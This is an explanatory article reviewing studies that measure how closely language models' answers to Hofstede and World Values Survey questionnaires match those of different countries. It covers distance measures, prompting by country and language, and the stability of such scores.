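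DeepSeek's models, although Chinese, were closer to the United States than to China in every condition. The closest match to the United States in the study was DeepSeek-V3 when Luther and Brown told it, in Chinese, to answer as a Chinese person. It was 63.25 points from the United States and 243.25 from China. With no country named, two models were closer to China, each in only one language. GPT-4 was closer to China in English (127.75 points from China and 191.75 from the United States), and GPT-4.1 was closer in Chinese (89.25 and 182.75).

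These distances all depend on the constant C, but subtracting a model's printed score as an American from its printed score as a Chinese person removes it. The difference can then be compared with the published gap between the two countries, which is what Hofstede expected new samples to reproduce. The table makes this comparison for the English prompts, in rounded points.

| China minus US | PDI | IDV | MAS | UAI | LTO | IVR |
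|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores (old table) | +40 | −71 | +4 | −16 | +61 | −44 |
| GPT-5 | +80 | −93 | −7 | +51 | −3 | −117 |
| GPT-4.1 | +83 | −35 | +16 | +31 | 0 | −37 |
| GPT-4o | +45 | −9 | +21 | +9 | +5 | −17 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | −19 | +37 | +24 | −22 | −35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +21 | −63 | +70 | +38 | +22 | −44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4 | −46 | +35 | 0 | +17 | −37 |

All six models portray Chinese people as less individualistic and less indulgent than Americans, in line with the published scores. None reproduces the published difference in uncertainty avoidance, on which China scores lower than the United States. Five models portray Chinese people as more anxious about the unknown than Americans, and DeepSeek-V3 shows no difference between the two groups.

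The table also shows that GPT-5 adapted a great deal to China but exaggerated the differences. It doubled the published gap on power distance and nearly tripled it on indulgence. Luther and Brown list it among the models unable to adapt to China because it stayed 164.25 points away even when they named the country in English. But exaggeration is a different fault from ignoring the instruction and would need a different remedy.

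### Eight models and six countries

*The American Ghost in the Machine* drops GPT-4o and adds Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. The eight models answered in English only, both by default and in the role of an average person from China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States, with 50 questionnaires for each.

By default, five of the eight models were closest to the United States, with DeepSeek-V3.1 the nearest at 52 points, followed by GPT-5 at 87. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran. Japan and China were furthest from the models overall, partly because their published scores are about 141 and 159 points from a flat profile of 50, compared with about 70 for India and 79 for Iran. It is harder to explain in this way why the models' total distance from the United States was the smallest, since India, Iran and France are all nearer to the flat profile.

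Naming the country helped only a little, reducing the total distance across all models and countries from 8,094 to 7,284, or from about 28 to 25 points per dimension.

| Country | Total distance, default | Total distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,027.74 | 892.13 |
| India | 1,275.93 | 991.45 |
| Iran | 1,128.68 | 1,168.59 |
| Japan | 1,675.41 | 1,355.34 |
| China | 1,676.56 | 1,387.84 |
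| France | 1,310.12 | 1,488.70 |

The results were worst for France. Every model that answered as a French person scored closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance over the six countries fell from 1,037 to 792 after prompting, while Llama 3.1's rose from 699 to 962. The paper reports these changes as 30.87 and −27.33 percent because it divides by the total after prompting. Relative to the totals before prompting, DeepSeek-V3.1's distance fell by 24 percent and Llama 3.1's rose by 38 percent.

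### A model from September 2026

Asseri and Asseri tested JEV, a model TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option rather than text, so there are no refusals or stray answers to interpret. The expected answer is the average of the options weighted by their probabilities. The researchers described 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched on gender and age, and asked the questions in English and Arabic using eight request formats. The 288,000 answers cost about $5.50.

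They avoided the constant by working only with differences between JEV's own profiles. Let d be the list of six differences between its Saudi and American personas, and h the same list for Hofstede's published scores. They calculated

share = (d · h) / |h|²

discrepancy = |d − h| / |h|

where d · h multiplies the two lists dimension by dimension and adds up the results, and |h| is the Euclidean length of h, here 94.3 points. The share measures how far the model moves in the published direction. The discrepancy also counts movement in other directions, and is 0 for a perfect match and 100 percent for a model that makes no difference between the nationalities.

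In English the share was high, at 87 percent, but so was the discrepancy, at 62 percent. JEV's Saudi personas scored 74 points lower than its American ones on individualism, close to the published gap of 66. On indulgence the gap was 43 points, compared with a published 16. On long-term orientation the Saudi personas scored 33 points lower than the American ones, whereas the published Saudi score is 10 points higher. In Arabic the share fell to 62 percent and the discrepancy stayed about the same, at 60 percent.

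The error on long-term orientation arises because the formula lowers the score when people are proud of their country or think it important to do a friend a service, and JEV's Saudi personas expressed both attitudes. Luther and Brown likewise found the most national pride in the answers their models gave as Indians and Chinese, which lowered those scores. Models may exaggerate the pride of non-Western countries. But the published scores for this dimension came from World Values Survey data, not the questionnaire's four questions, so the questionnaire may account for part of the mismatch.

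Without a persona, JEV was 61.5 points from its American personas and 111 from its Saudi ones. But nearly all of the 61.5 points lay in directions unrelated to the difference between the two nationalities, so the smaller distance does not mean that JEV answered like an American.

*Whose Values Are Generated?*, from the same months, gives a rough comparison with image generators. It scored pictures from six systems on Hofstede's dimensions, from −1 to 1, without using the questionnaire. Naming China instead of the United States in an English prompt raised power distance by 0.31 and lowered individualism by 0.22. Both changes agree with the published Hofstede scores, but for most systems every dimension's score kept the same sign whichever country the prompt named.

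### Whether repeated answers make a population

Luther and Brown based their 20 and 50 repetitions on the VSM manual, which sets a minimum of 20 respondents per country and recommends 50. They treated each combination of model and prompt as a population and hoped that a high temperature would imitate the variety of opinion within a population.

The models' answers often didn't vary. DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.5 on uncertainty avoidance in all six conditions of the two-country study. In the six-country study, Llama 3.1 had default scores of 50, 35, −35, −25, 25 and −5 before the constants were added, all of which are possible if the mean answer to each question is a whole number. Changing one of the 50 answers to a question by one point would have moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Llama almost certainly gave the same answer to each question all 50 times, so its "population" amounted to a single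 respondent.

More variation would not have solved the problem. Suppose a model answers 2 in 60 percent of runs and 3 in the rest. A thousand runs would give a precise estimate of its mean, 2.4, but would not show how many people in any country would answer 2. The prompt also discourages variety because it always specifies an average person. The six-country study also falls short of the manual's minimum of ten countries, although Luther and Brown suggest that its 56 combinations of model and prompt meet that minimum.

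Asseri and Asseri handle this better. They counted the 12 matched pairs of personas as their observations, not the 30 repetitions of each prompt, because JEV's repeated answers were nearly identical (an intraclass correlation of 0.997, where 1 means that repetition adds no variation). Their margins of error describe variation between personas they wrote themselves, which they warn are not a sample of people. Some differences between the personas were implausible. The gap in masculinity between old and young Saudi personas was 88 points, larger than any difference between the two nationalities.

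In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Naming the culture brought models' answers closer to those of the participants, but the simulated answers were still less diverse than the real ones and resembled some subgroups much more than others.

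## Comparing a model with the World Values Survey

Comparisons with the World Values Survey avoid the problem of Hofstede's unpublished constants, because researchers can apply the same calculation to a model's answers as to people's. In one of the two main methods, they reduce ten answers to a point on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map and measure its distance from each country's point. In the other, they keep the questions separate and compare how the model's and people's answers are distributed across the options.

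### From ten answers to a point on the map

Five of the map's ten questions mainly determine a society's position between survival and self-expression values. They cover happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and which goals the country should put first, such as keeping order or protecting free speech. The other five mainly determine a society's position between traditional and secular-rational values. They cover the importance of God, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, respect for authority, and the qualities children should learn at home.

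The trust question has two options and the question about God has ten, so researchers first standardise the answers by subtracting each question's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then use principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of the answers that varies most across the data, and the second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Varimax rotation then turns the two axes so that each question counts mostly towards one of them.

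Researchers can analyse survey answers by country or by person. *World Value Survey Data* describes the map's two indices as built from country scores, and at that level they explain more than 70 percent of the variation. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) instead analyses 393,536 individual responses and then averages the results by country. Its two components explain only 39 percent of the variation in the answers, because people differ in many ways that the map leaves out.

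The last step converts the component scores, PC1 and PC2, into map coordinates:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

A model with component scores of 1.6 and 0.3 has x = 2.896 + 0.38 ≈ 3.28 and y = 0.483 − 0.01 ≈ 0.47. This point lies far towards self-expression values on the x-axis and slightly towards secular values on the y-axis. Its Euclidean distance from a country at (1.28, 1.47) is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24.

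Researchers standardise a model's answers with the survey's means and standard deviations, then apply the survey's weights. Adding a model therefore doesn't change any other model's position, unlike in Luther and Brown's studies.

A country's point is an average of many people's answers, while a model usually gives one answer to each question. In an invented example, 25 percent of all respondents say that most people can be trusted, which makes the standard deviation about 0.43. A country where 60 percent say so has a standardised score of (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 0.8. A model that always gives that country's most common answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, which overshoots the country's score even though the answer matches the majority's.

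The map also loses the detail of individual questions. If trust and petition signing had equal weight on the horizontal axis, a model that scored one standard deviation too high on trust and one too low on petition signing would land on a country's point despite being wrong on both questions.

### Five GPT models from 2020 to 2024

Later work with the map follows the approach of Tao and colleagues. Their paper dates from 2023, but the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024 covers five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024, all now old. They compared the models with 107 countries and territories, using survey data from 2005 to 2022.

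To get default answers, the researchers told each model to respond as "an average human being", then varied the phrase, for instance to "a typical person" or "a world citizen". They averaged each model's positions across ten such wordings, except for GPT-3, which they had tested with only one wording when OpenAI withdrew it. They set the temperature to 0 to keep the answers consistent.

By default, all five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20), GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands (0.21) and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden (0.24). All three were furthest from Jordan, with GPT-4o at a distance of 4.10. The five models' answers favoured self-expression to a similar degree but varied more on the traditional-secular axis. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers and GPT-4-turbo gave more traditional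 ones, with no trend over time.

For cultural prompting, Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as a person born and living in a given country. The table shows the models' average distance from the countries with and without this prompting, and the share of countries for which the prompting reduced the distance.

| Model | Average distance, default | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
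|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The last column counts every improvement, however small. GPT-3 came closer to more countries than GPT-4o did, but its average distance fell by only 12 percent, compared with 35 percent for GPT-4o.

Naming the country also made some errors much larger, which the averages don't show. It reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra had results similar to Finland's. GPT-4o was already so close to Finland that it had little room to improve, but that alone doesn't explain an error of more than two units. There was more room to improve on Taiwan, yet that distance grew from 2.40 to 3.94. Overshooting,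 as in the trust example, may be one cause. A tool that named the user's country in every prompt would have made GPT-4o less accurate for some of the countries it already matched.

Tao and colleagues asked their questions only in English, and they warn that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary conversations. In 2026, researchers repeated the map procedure with twelve models and ran new tests of country personas, so the distances in the table are best read as historical results.

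### Comparing the whole spread of answers

Two populations can have the same average opinion even if people disagree much more in one than in the other. To capture this difference, researchers compare the share of answers that goes to each option, called the distribution. They commonly use two measures to compare distributions.

Jensen–Shannon distance measures how easily an observer could tell from a single answer which of two distributions it came from. If pₖ is the share of people who choose option k, mₖ is the model's share and aₖ is the average of the two, then

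Jensen–Shannon distance = √( ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/aₖ) + ½ Σ mₖ log₂(mₖ/aₖ) )

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common.

Wasserstein distance measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving one percent of the answers by two steps costs twice as much as moving them by one. For options numbered 1 to K,

Wasserstein distance = |P₁ − M₁| + |P₂ − M₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Mₖ₋₁|, with k = K

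where P₁ is the share of people who chose option 1, P₂ the share who chose option 1 or 2, and so on, and M₁, M₂ and the rest are the same running totals for the model.

Suppose half of people answer 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answer 5, while the model always answers 3. Both means are 3, so comparing averages would show a perfect match. But every person's answer would have to move two steps to reach the model's, so the Wasserstein distance is 2. The formula gives the same result. The running totals are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for people and 0, 0, 1 and 1 for the model, and the four differences of 0.5 add up to 2.

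The table compares the same divided population with other models.

| Model's answers | Difference in means | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Always 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 20 percent on each option | 0 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

The measures rank the models differently. Wasserstein distance gives a better score to the model that spreads its answers evenly, while Jensen–Shannon distance gives a better score to a model that repeats the answer of one camp. Each measure gives the same score to a model that always answers 1 and a model that always answers 5, although these are opposite opinions. A distribution distance shows how far a model is from a population but not in which direction. Researchers can at least see the direction on the cultural map.

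### GlobalOpinionQA and WorldValuesBench

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied this approach to cross-national surveys in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, now long out of date, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They measured its similarity to a country as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between these probabilities and the distribution of that country's answers, averaged over the questions.

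By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers were also often far more one-sided than people's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy. Training models on survey data can also cause this loss of variety, called flattening.

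Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a named country would respond, and its answers became most similar to that country's. On individual questions, however, the model could still exaggerate a country's views. About 31 percent of Russians, and about as many Americans, called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The probability the model assigned to that answer rose from 0.8 percent by default to 73.9 percent when it was asked how a Russian would respond. It then assigned 0.5 percent to "morally acceptable", which 42.1 percent of Russians chose. Its explanation cited Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values.

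Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have the same effect as naming the country. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion. One question was whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. When prompted in English to answer as a Turkish person, the model answered yes, as did 57 percent of Turkish respondents, but when asked in Turkish with no country named, it gave an answer in favor of free speech.

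Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *WORLDVALUESBENCH* that Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the answer options. If everyone in a population answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 2 gets the same distance as one that always answers 10. Zhao and colleagues therefore used Wasserstein distance, after rescaling every question to run from 0 to 1 so that long scales would not count for more. On this scale, the distance of 2 in the five-point example becomes 0.5.

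The WorldValuesBench dataset also goes below the country level, pairing the answers of about 93,000 World Values Survey respondents with information about each person, for a total of more than 20 million examples. The first test used 36 questions and grouped people by continent, education, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The model received each sampled respondent's profile and predicted that person's answer. The test then compared the distributions of predicted and actual answers.

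| Model | Questions with a distance below 0.2 | Questions with a distance below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 11.1% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0% | 33.3% |

A threshold of 0.2 is lenient. In the example of the divided population, a model with no information about anyone would have a rescaled distance of exactly 0.2 if it spread its answers evenly over the five options. Alpaca and Vicuna did worse overall than an even spread. Adding personal details made their predictions worse but improved those of Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the stricter threshold, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched urban respondents on more questions than rural ones, which a comparison of whole countries would not show. These models are old too, but the dataset can be used to test newer ones.

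### Countries, languages and survey waves

The broadest of these comparisons includes a more recent model, GPT-5. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models on 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 countries and regions. They took their formula from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, who had used opinion polls to compare models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. For a question with N options,

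alignment = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)

and the final score is the average over all the questions. The divided population and the model that always answers 3 have an alignment of 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

Liu and colleagues asked the models to write out a percentage for each option, because earlier research had found that this reproduces human distributions better than reading the model's internal probabilities. The written percentages measure how a model estimates that opinions are distributed, rather than how often it expresses each opinion itself. A chatbot could correctly estimate that 40 percent of people agree with a statement and still give every user the same opinion about it.

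GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States, 0.895 for Chile, 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. On a five-point scale, its score for the United States corresponds to an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.4 steps, and its score for Egypt to about 0.9 steps. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did not match China especially well.

Some countries are easier to match because their opinions are closer to the world average. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues used as a baseline how well the average human distribution matched each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the baseline did, some other developed countries better, and most of the rest worse. It did worse than the baseline even for Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, where its scores were high. The baseline helps interpret the scores, but it is less convincing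 as the ideal that Liu and colleagues suggest, because a model that matched the average human perfectly would still misrepresent many countries.

They also tested whether the language of the prompt matters, using eight languages and ten countries. They chose countries where the survey had used only one language, and took the questions from the survey's own translations. The table gives their alignment scores for China and Germany.

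| Prompt | China, average of eight models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average of eight models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| National language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| National language, country named | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |
| National language, country named, five real distributions shown | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.922 |

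On average, switching to the national language helped about as much as naming the country in English, and doing both helped more. Across all ten countries, switching the language improved alignment in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude that language steers models more effectively than existing methods, but GPT-5's results for China and Germany don't support that. Naming China in English raised the model's score by 0.061, while switching to Chinese raised it by 0.025. Switching to German without naming Germany did not help.

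The finding seems to contradict Durmus and colleagues, who saw little benefit from translation. Part of the difference may come from the models, the translations or the ways of obtaining a distribution. The two studies also applied different tests. Durmus and colleagues tested whether the speakers' country became the one most similar to the model, while Liu and colleagues tested whether that country's similarity score rose, which can happen without it becoming the closest match. The score can also rise because the model spreads its percentages more evenly, which may bring it closer to many countries.

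For the comparison over time, Liu and colleagues used 75 questions from three waves of the survey (2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022). GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave best. They suggest that recent internet text and the opinions of present-day annotators may explain this. They tested only countries for which a model's alignment was within 0.02 of the baseline, so the result may not apply to countries that the models match badly, such as Egypt.

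### Whether better language skills bring closer values

If models absorbed a society's values along with its language, their cultural alignment should improve as they became more fluent. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with nine models, all now old or small, from Google's Gemma, the Allen Institute's OLMo and OpenAI's GPT-turbo series.

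The model was told to imagine asking ten random people about a topic, because direct survey questions tend to produce too much agreement. GPT-4.1 mini then labelled each imagined reply as for, against or neither. The value polarity score is the number of replies in favour divided by the number either for or against, so seven for, one against and two neutral replies give 7/8, or 0.875. A population's score is the share of survey respondents in favour. Alignment is the rank correlation between the model's scores and the population's across all topics.

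A model can score well on this measure by ordering the topics correctly, even if it gets the levels of support wrong. If a model underestimated support on every topic by 20 percentage points, it could still have a perfect correlation. The measure also separates countries poorly, because most pairs of the countries studied have correlations between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that matches Denmark well will probably match the Netherlands fairly well too.

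Rystrøm and colleagues analysed the results with a mixed-effects regression, which gives each model its own starting level so that repeated measurements of one model don't count as evidence about several. In simplified form,

alignment = model's starting level + b₁ · self-consistency + b₂ · multilingual ability + error

Self-consistency is how closely a model's scores agree when researchers repeat the same topics, and multilingual ability is its performance on language benchmarks. There is a separate coefficient b₂ for each model family and language. If better language skills brought a model's values closer to those in the survey, every b₂ would be positive.

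| Family | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | positive* | positive* | positive* | positive* |
| OLMo | 0.44* | 0.29* | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| GPT-turbo | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.24* | −0.30* |

*Statistically significant.

Only Gemma showed the expected link between better language skills and better alignment in all four languages. Among the GPT models, better language skills went with worse alignment in English and Portuguese, although so few models give little basis for a general rule. Self-consistency predicted alignment more reliably, with coefficients between 0.41 and 0.72, so some apparent gains in alignment may just be reductions in noise.

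*MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models' factual knowledge with 1,064 questions written from native sources in 11 language groups. It found that models with strong multilingual performance could still have weak cultural knowledge. Knowing facts about a culture is different from matching its values, but a model that speaks the language doesn't necessarily do either.

Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the models were closer to the United States than to the countries where people speak the language of the prompt. All nine models were closer to the United States in English and Portuguese, compared with one in Danish and none in Dutch. They suggest that a language used mainly in one country gives a model more uniform training data, which protects it from American bias.

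The February 2025 preprint by Rystrøm and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. Five of its six models had an American bias in Dutch, and none had one in Portuguese. The published version added the three OLMo models, but that cannot explain why the bias in Dutch also disappeared from the Gemma and GPT models. Rystrøm and colleagues also replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that labelled the replies, and checked the new model against 200 human labels, finding 91 percent agreement. The published figures are therefore more credible, but the explanation about single-country languages depends on a pattern that was absent from the preprint a few months earlier.

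## Checking that a score is stable before interpreting it

Results for the same model can change from one test to the next, as the two versions of Rystrøm and colleagues' study showed. Before comparing a model with a country, researchers need to know how much the model's score varies for reasons unrelated to culture.

### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' map study with twelve models and measured how stable the answers were. They put the map's ten questions to each model in English and calculated three standard deviations for each question:

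- Variation across random seeds (σ_seed). A seed is a number that starts a program's random choices, so a new seed can produce a different answer to an identical prompt. Each model answered every question ten times under the same instruction.
- Variation across prompt wordings (σ_prompt). Nguyen and Ahmad wrote 30 instructions by combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The survey question itself stayed the same.
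- Spread between models (σ_models). This is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. Nguyen and Ahmad call it the cultural signal.

The noise-to-signal ratio is

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models

Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.4 across seeds and 0.9 across wordings, and the spread between models is 1.2. The ratio is (0.4 + 0.9)/1.2 = 1.08, which is above the threshold of 1, so the model fails. The noise is larger than the typical difference between models, and one answer isn't enough to reliably distinguish this model from the average one. If the two kinds of noise are independent, they are usually combined by taking the root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(0.4² + 0.9²)/1.2 = 0.82, and the model passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose simple addition because it gives an upper bound on the noise.

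The denominator is the spread between models, so the ratio is higher when the models in the panel are similar. If the spread in the example were 0.6, the ratio would be 2.17, even though the model had given the same answers. Adding a model with very different scores to the panel would lower the ratio for all the others. A low ratio means that researchers can tell one model from another. They would have to compare the noise with the spread between countries to tell whether a model is closer to Finland or to Jordan. The denominator is also imprecise, because a standard deviation estimated from twelve models has a standard error of roughly 20 percent. A ratio of 1.08 is therefore hard to distinguish from one of 0.9.

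### Twelve models on the map

After refusals, 117 of the 120 model-question pairs were valid. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of them (42 percent) and above 2 in 14, with a median of 0.87. Combining the noise by root sum of squares would reduce the 49 failures to about 37, still almost a third of the valid pairs. In the table, a higher first coordinate means more self-expression, and a higher second coordinate means more secular values.

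| Model | Position, neutral tone | Median ratio | Questions above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | (6.05, −1.72) | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | (1.81, 3.96) | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | (3.38, −0.60) | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | (1.28, 0.39) | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | (3.66, −1.51) | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | (3.00, −1.16) | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
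| Gemma2-2B | (0.88, 2.11) | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | (3.66, 0.18) | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | (2.72, 3.77) | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | (3.28, 0.53) | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Most of these models are small or old. GPT-4o failed on six questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two, with the same prompts in the same period, so a larger model was not necessarily more stable. The three commercial models had a lower median ratio than the open ones (0.46 against 1.05), but the tests differed slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no seed setting, so its variation across seeds was 0 by construction. The GPT models ran at their default temperature even in the wording test, so their variation across wordings includes some sampling noise.

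A model's answers can also be unstable when its ratio is low. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first under 25 of the 29 other wordings. Its ratio was only 0.57 because the models' average answers to that question differed so much.

Changing only the tone could move a model far on the map. When the tone changed from neutral to one of the others, Mistral-7B shifted by 2.41 map units and Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Mistral-7B's shift is more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in Tao and colleagues' study. However, Mistral-7B is an extreme case, and its shift is based on fewer complete sets of answers because it gave usable answers about God and abortion under only 18 of the 30 wordings.

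Averaging over many prompts reduces some of this noise. If ten wordings vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.9, their average has a standard error of about 0.28. But each position in the tone comparison was already an average over the ten descriptions of the respondent. When a friendly or combative tone shifts all ten in the same direction, the average shifts too.

Every model with a position fell in the self-expression half of the map. Their average position, (2.97, 0.59), was only 0.39 units from the reference point that Nguyen and Ahmad took from Tao and colleagues. That match is less impressive than it looks, because the models ranged from −1.72 to 3.96 on the secular axis and their differences cancelled out in the average. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two most consistent models, scored too high on that axis to fit on the published chart. Its stable answers are not evidence that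 it resembles any real population.

### Refusals as missing data

Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 wordings. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, likewise refused to answer the question about national pride. Placing a model on the map requires answers to all ten questions, so neither model could be placed. Treating refusals as zero variation would have made both models look perfectly stable on questions they refused to answer.

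Partial refusals can have the same effect. AceGPT-7B answered the question about the importance of God under only four of the 30 wordings, and its variation across wordings was 0 because those four answers were identical. Refusal can also depend on the sampling temperature. AceGPT-7B never rated its national pride at temperature 0 but did so in five of ten runs at temperature 1.

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that models are most likely to refuse the most informative questions. Attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and national identity do much to separate societies on the map, but safety training discourages models from taking sides on these subjects. More effective safety training therefore makes the questionnaire less useful to researchers. This explanation is plausible, but three refused pairs from two small models are weak evidence for it.

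Filling in missing answers creates new problems. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT-7B a neutral value for national pride, which put it at about (0.5, 1.5). Its nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. They don't accept this as a real position because it depends on an answer the model didn't give.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals didn't work either. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B often refused the survey's own question, "How important is God in your life?" The reworded question was the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45 and a maximum of 7.31. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95 and the abortion question became the least reliable, at 1.38. They conclude that rewording can move a problem from one question to another.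 But the wording of the abortion question never changed, so it may already have been the second least reliable. The results are better evidence that a paraphrase can replace visible refusals with noisy answers.

### Changing the order and format of the answers

Nguyen and Ahmad varied the instruction but kept the answer options in the same order, which probably left out the largest source of noise. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) calculated how often four families of models gave their most common answer to a question when its presentation changed. On questions about opinions and values, including some from the World Values Survey, the average was 0.888 when they paraphrased the instruction and 0.328 when they shuffled the options. Shuffling affected factual questions less, with an average of 0.485.

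The effect of answer order doesn't always average out over many questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the models favoured options near the end of the list. It corrected for this by reversing the scale for half of the samples and converting those answers back before averaging.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared such shifts with real differences between countries. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often moved a model's answers by more than that.

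Khan and colleagues also found instability in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated them. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between letters with long-term and short-term tones, but only 0.015 on the preference involving power distance. Telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed some preferences. They regard these roles as equivalent for judging a letter, but a manager and an applicant could reasonably want different things from it.

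The effect of asking for reasons also depends on how the model picks its words. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measured the average squared difference between models' and people's answers to the World Values Survey, with answers rescaled to 0–1. When an older Mistral model gave its reasons first and sampled its words, it differed from Americans by 0.022. When it gave its reasons first but always chose the most likely next word, it differed by 0.188. Germans and Iranians, the most dissimilar populations in the study, differed by 0.069. Changing this one setting therefore made the model's answers go from close to Americans' to unlike those of any population in the study.

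### Extrapolation, steering and the neutral option

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a model's match with a culture on a few dimensions predicts its match on the rest. They divided 65 countries among the five models, had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire as a person from its countries, and grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two dimensions agreed with the grouping based on all six about as little as random groupings would. As they added dimensions, agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

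The same happened with the human country scores. The failure therefore comes at least as much from Hofstede's dimensions, which describe different things, as from the models. Part of the rise was also automatic, because a grouping based on five of the six dimensions shares most of its data with the grouping based on all six. Still, measuring only individualism does not justify calling a model "culturally American" in general.

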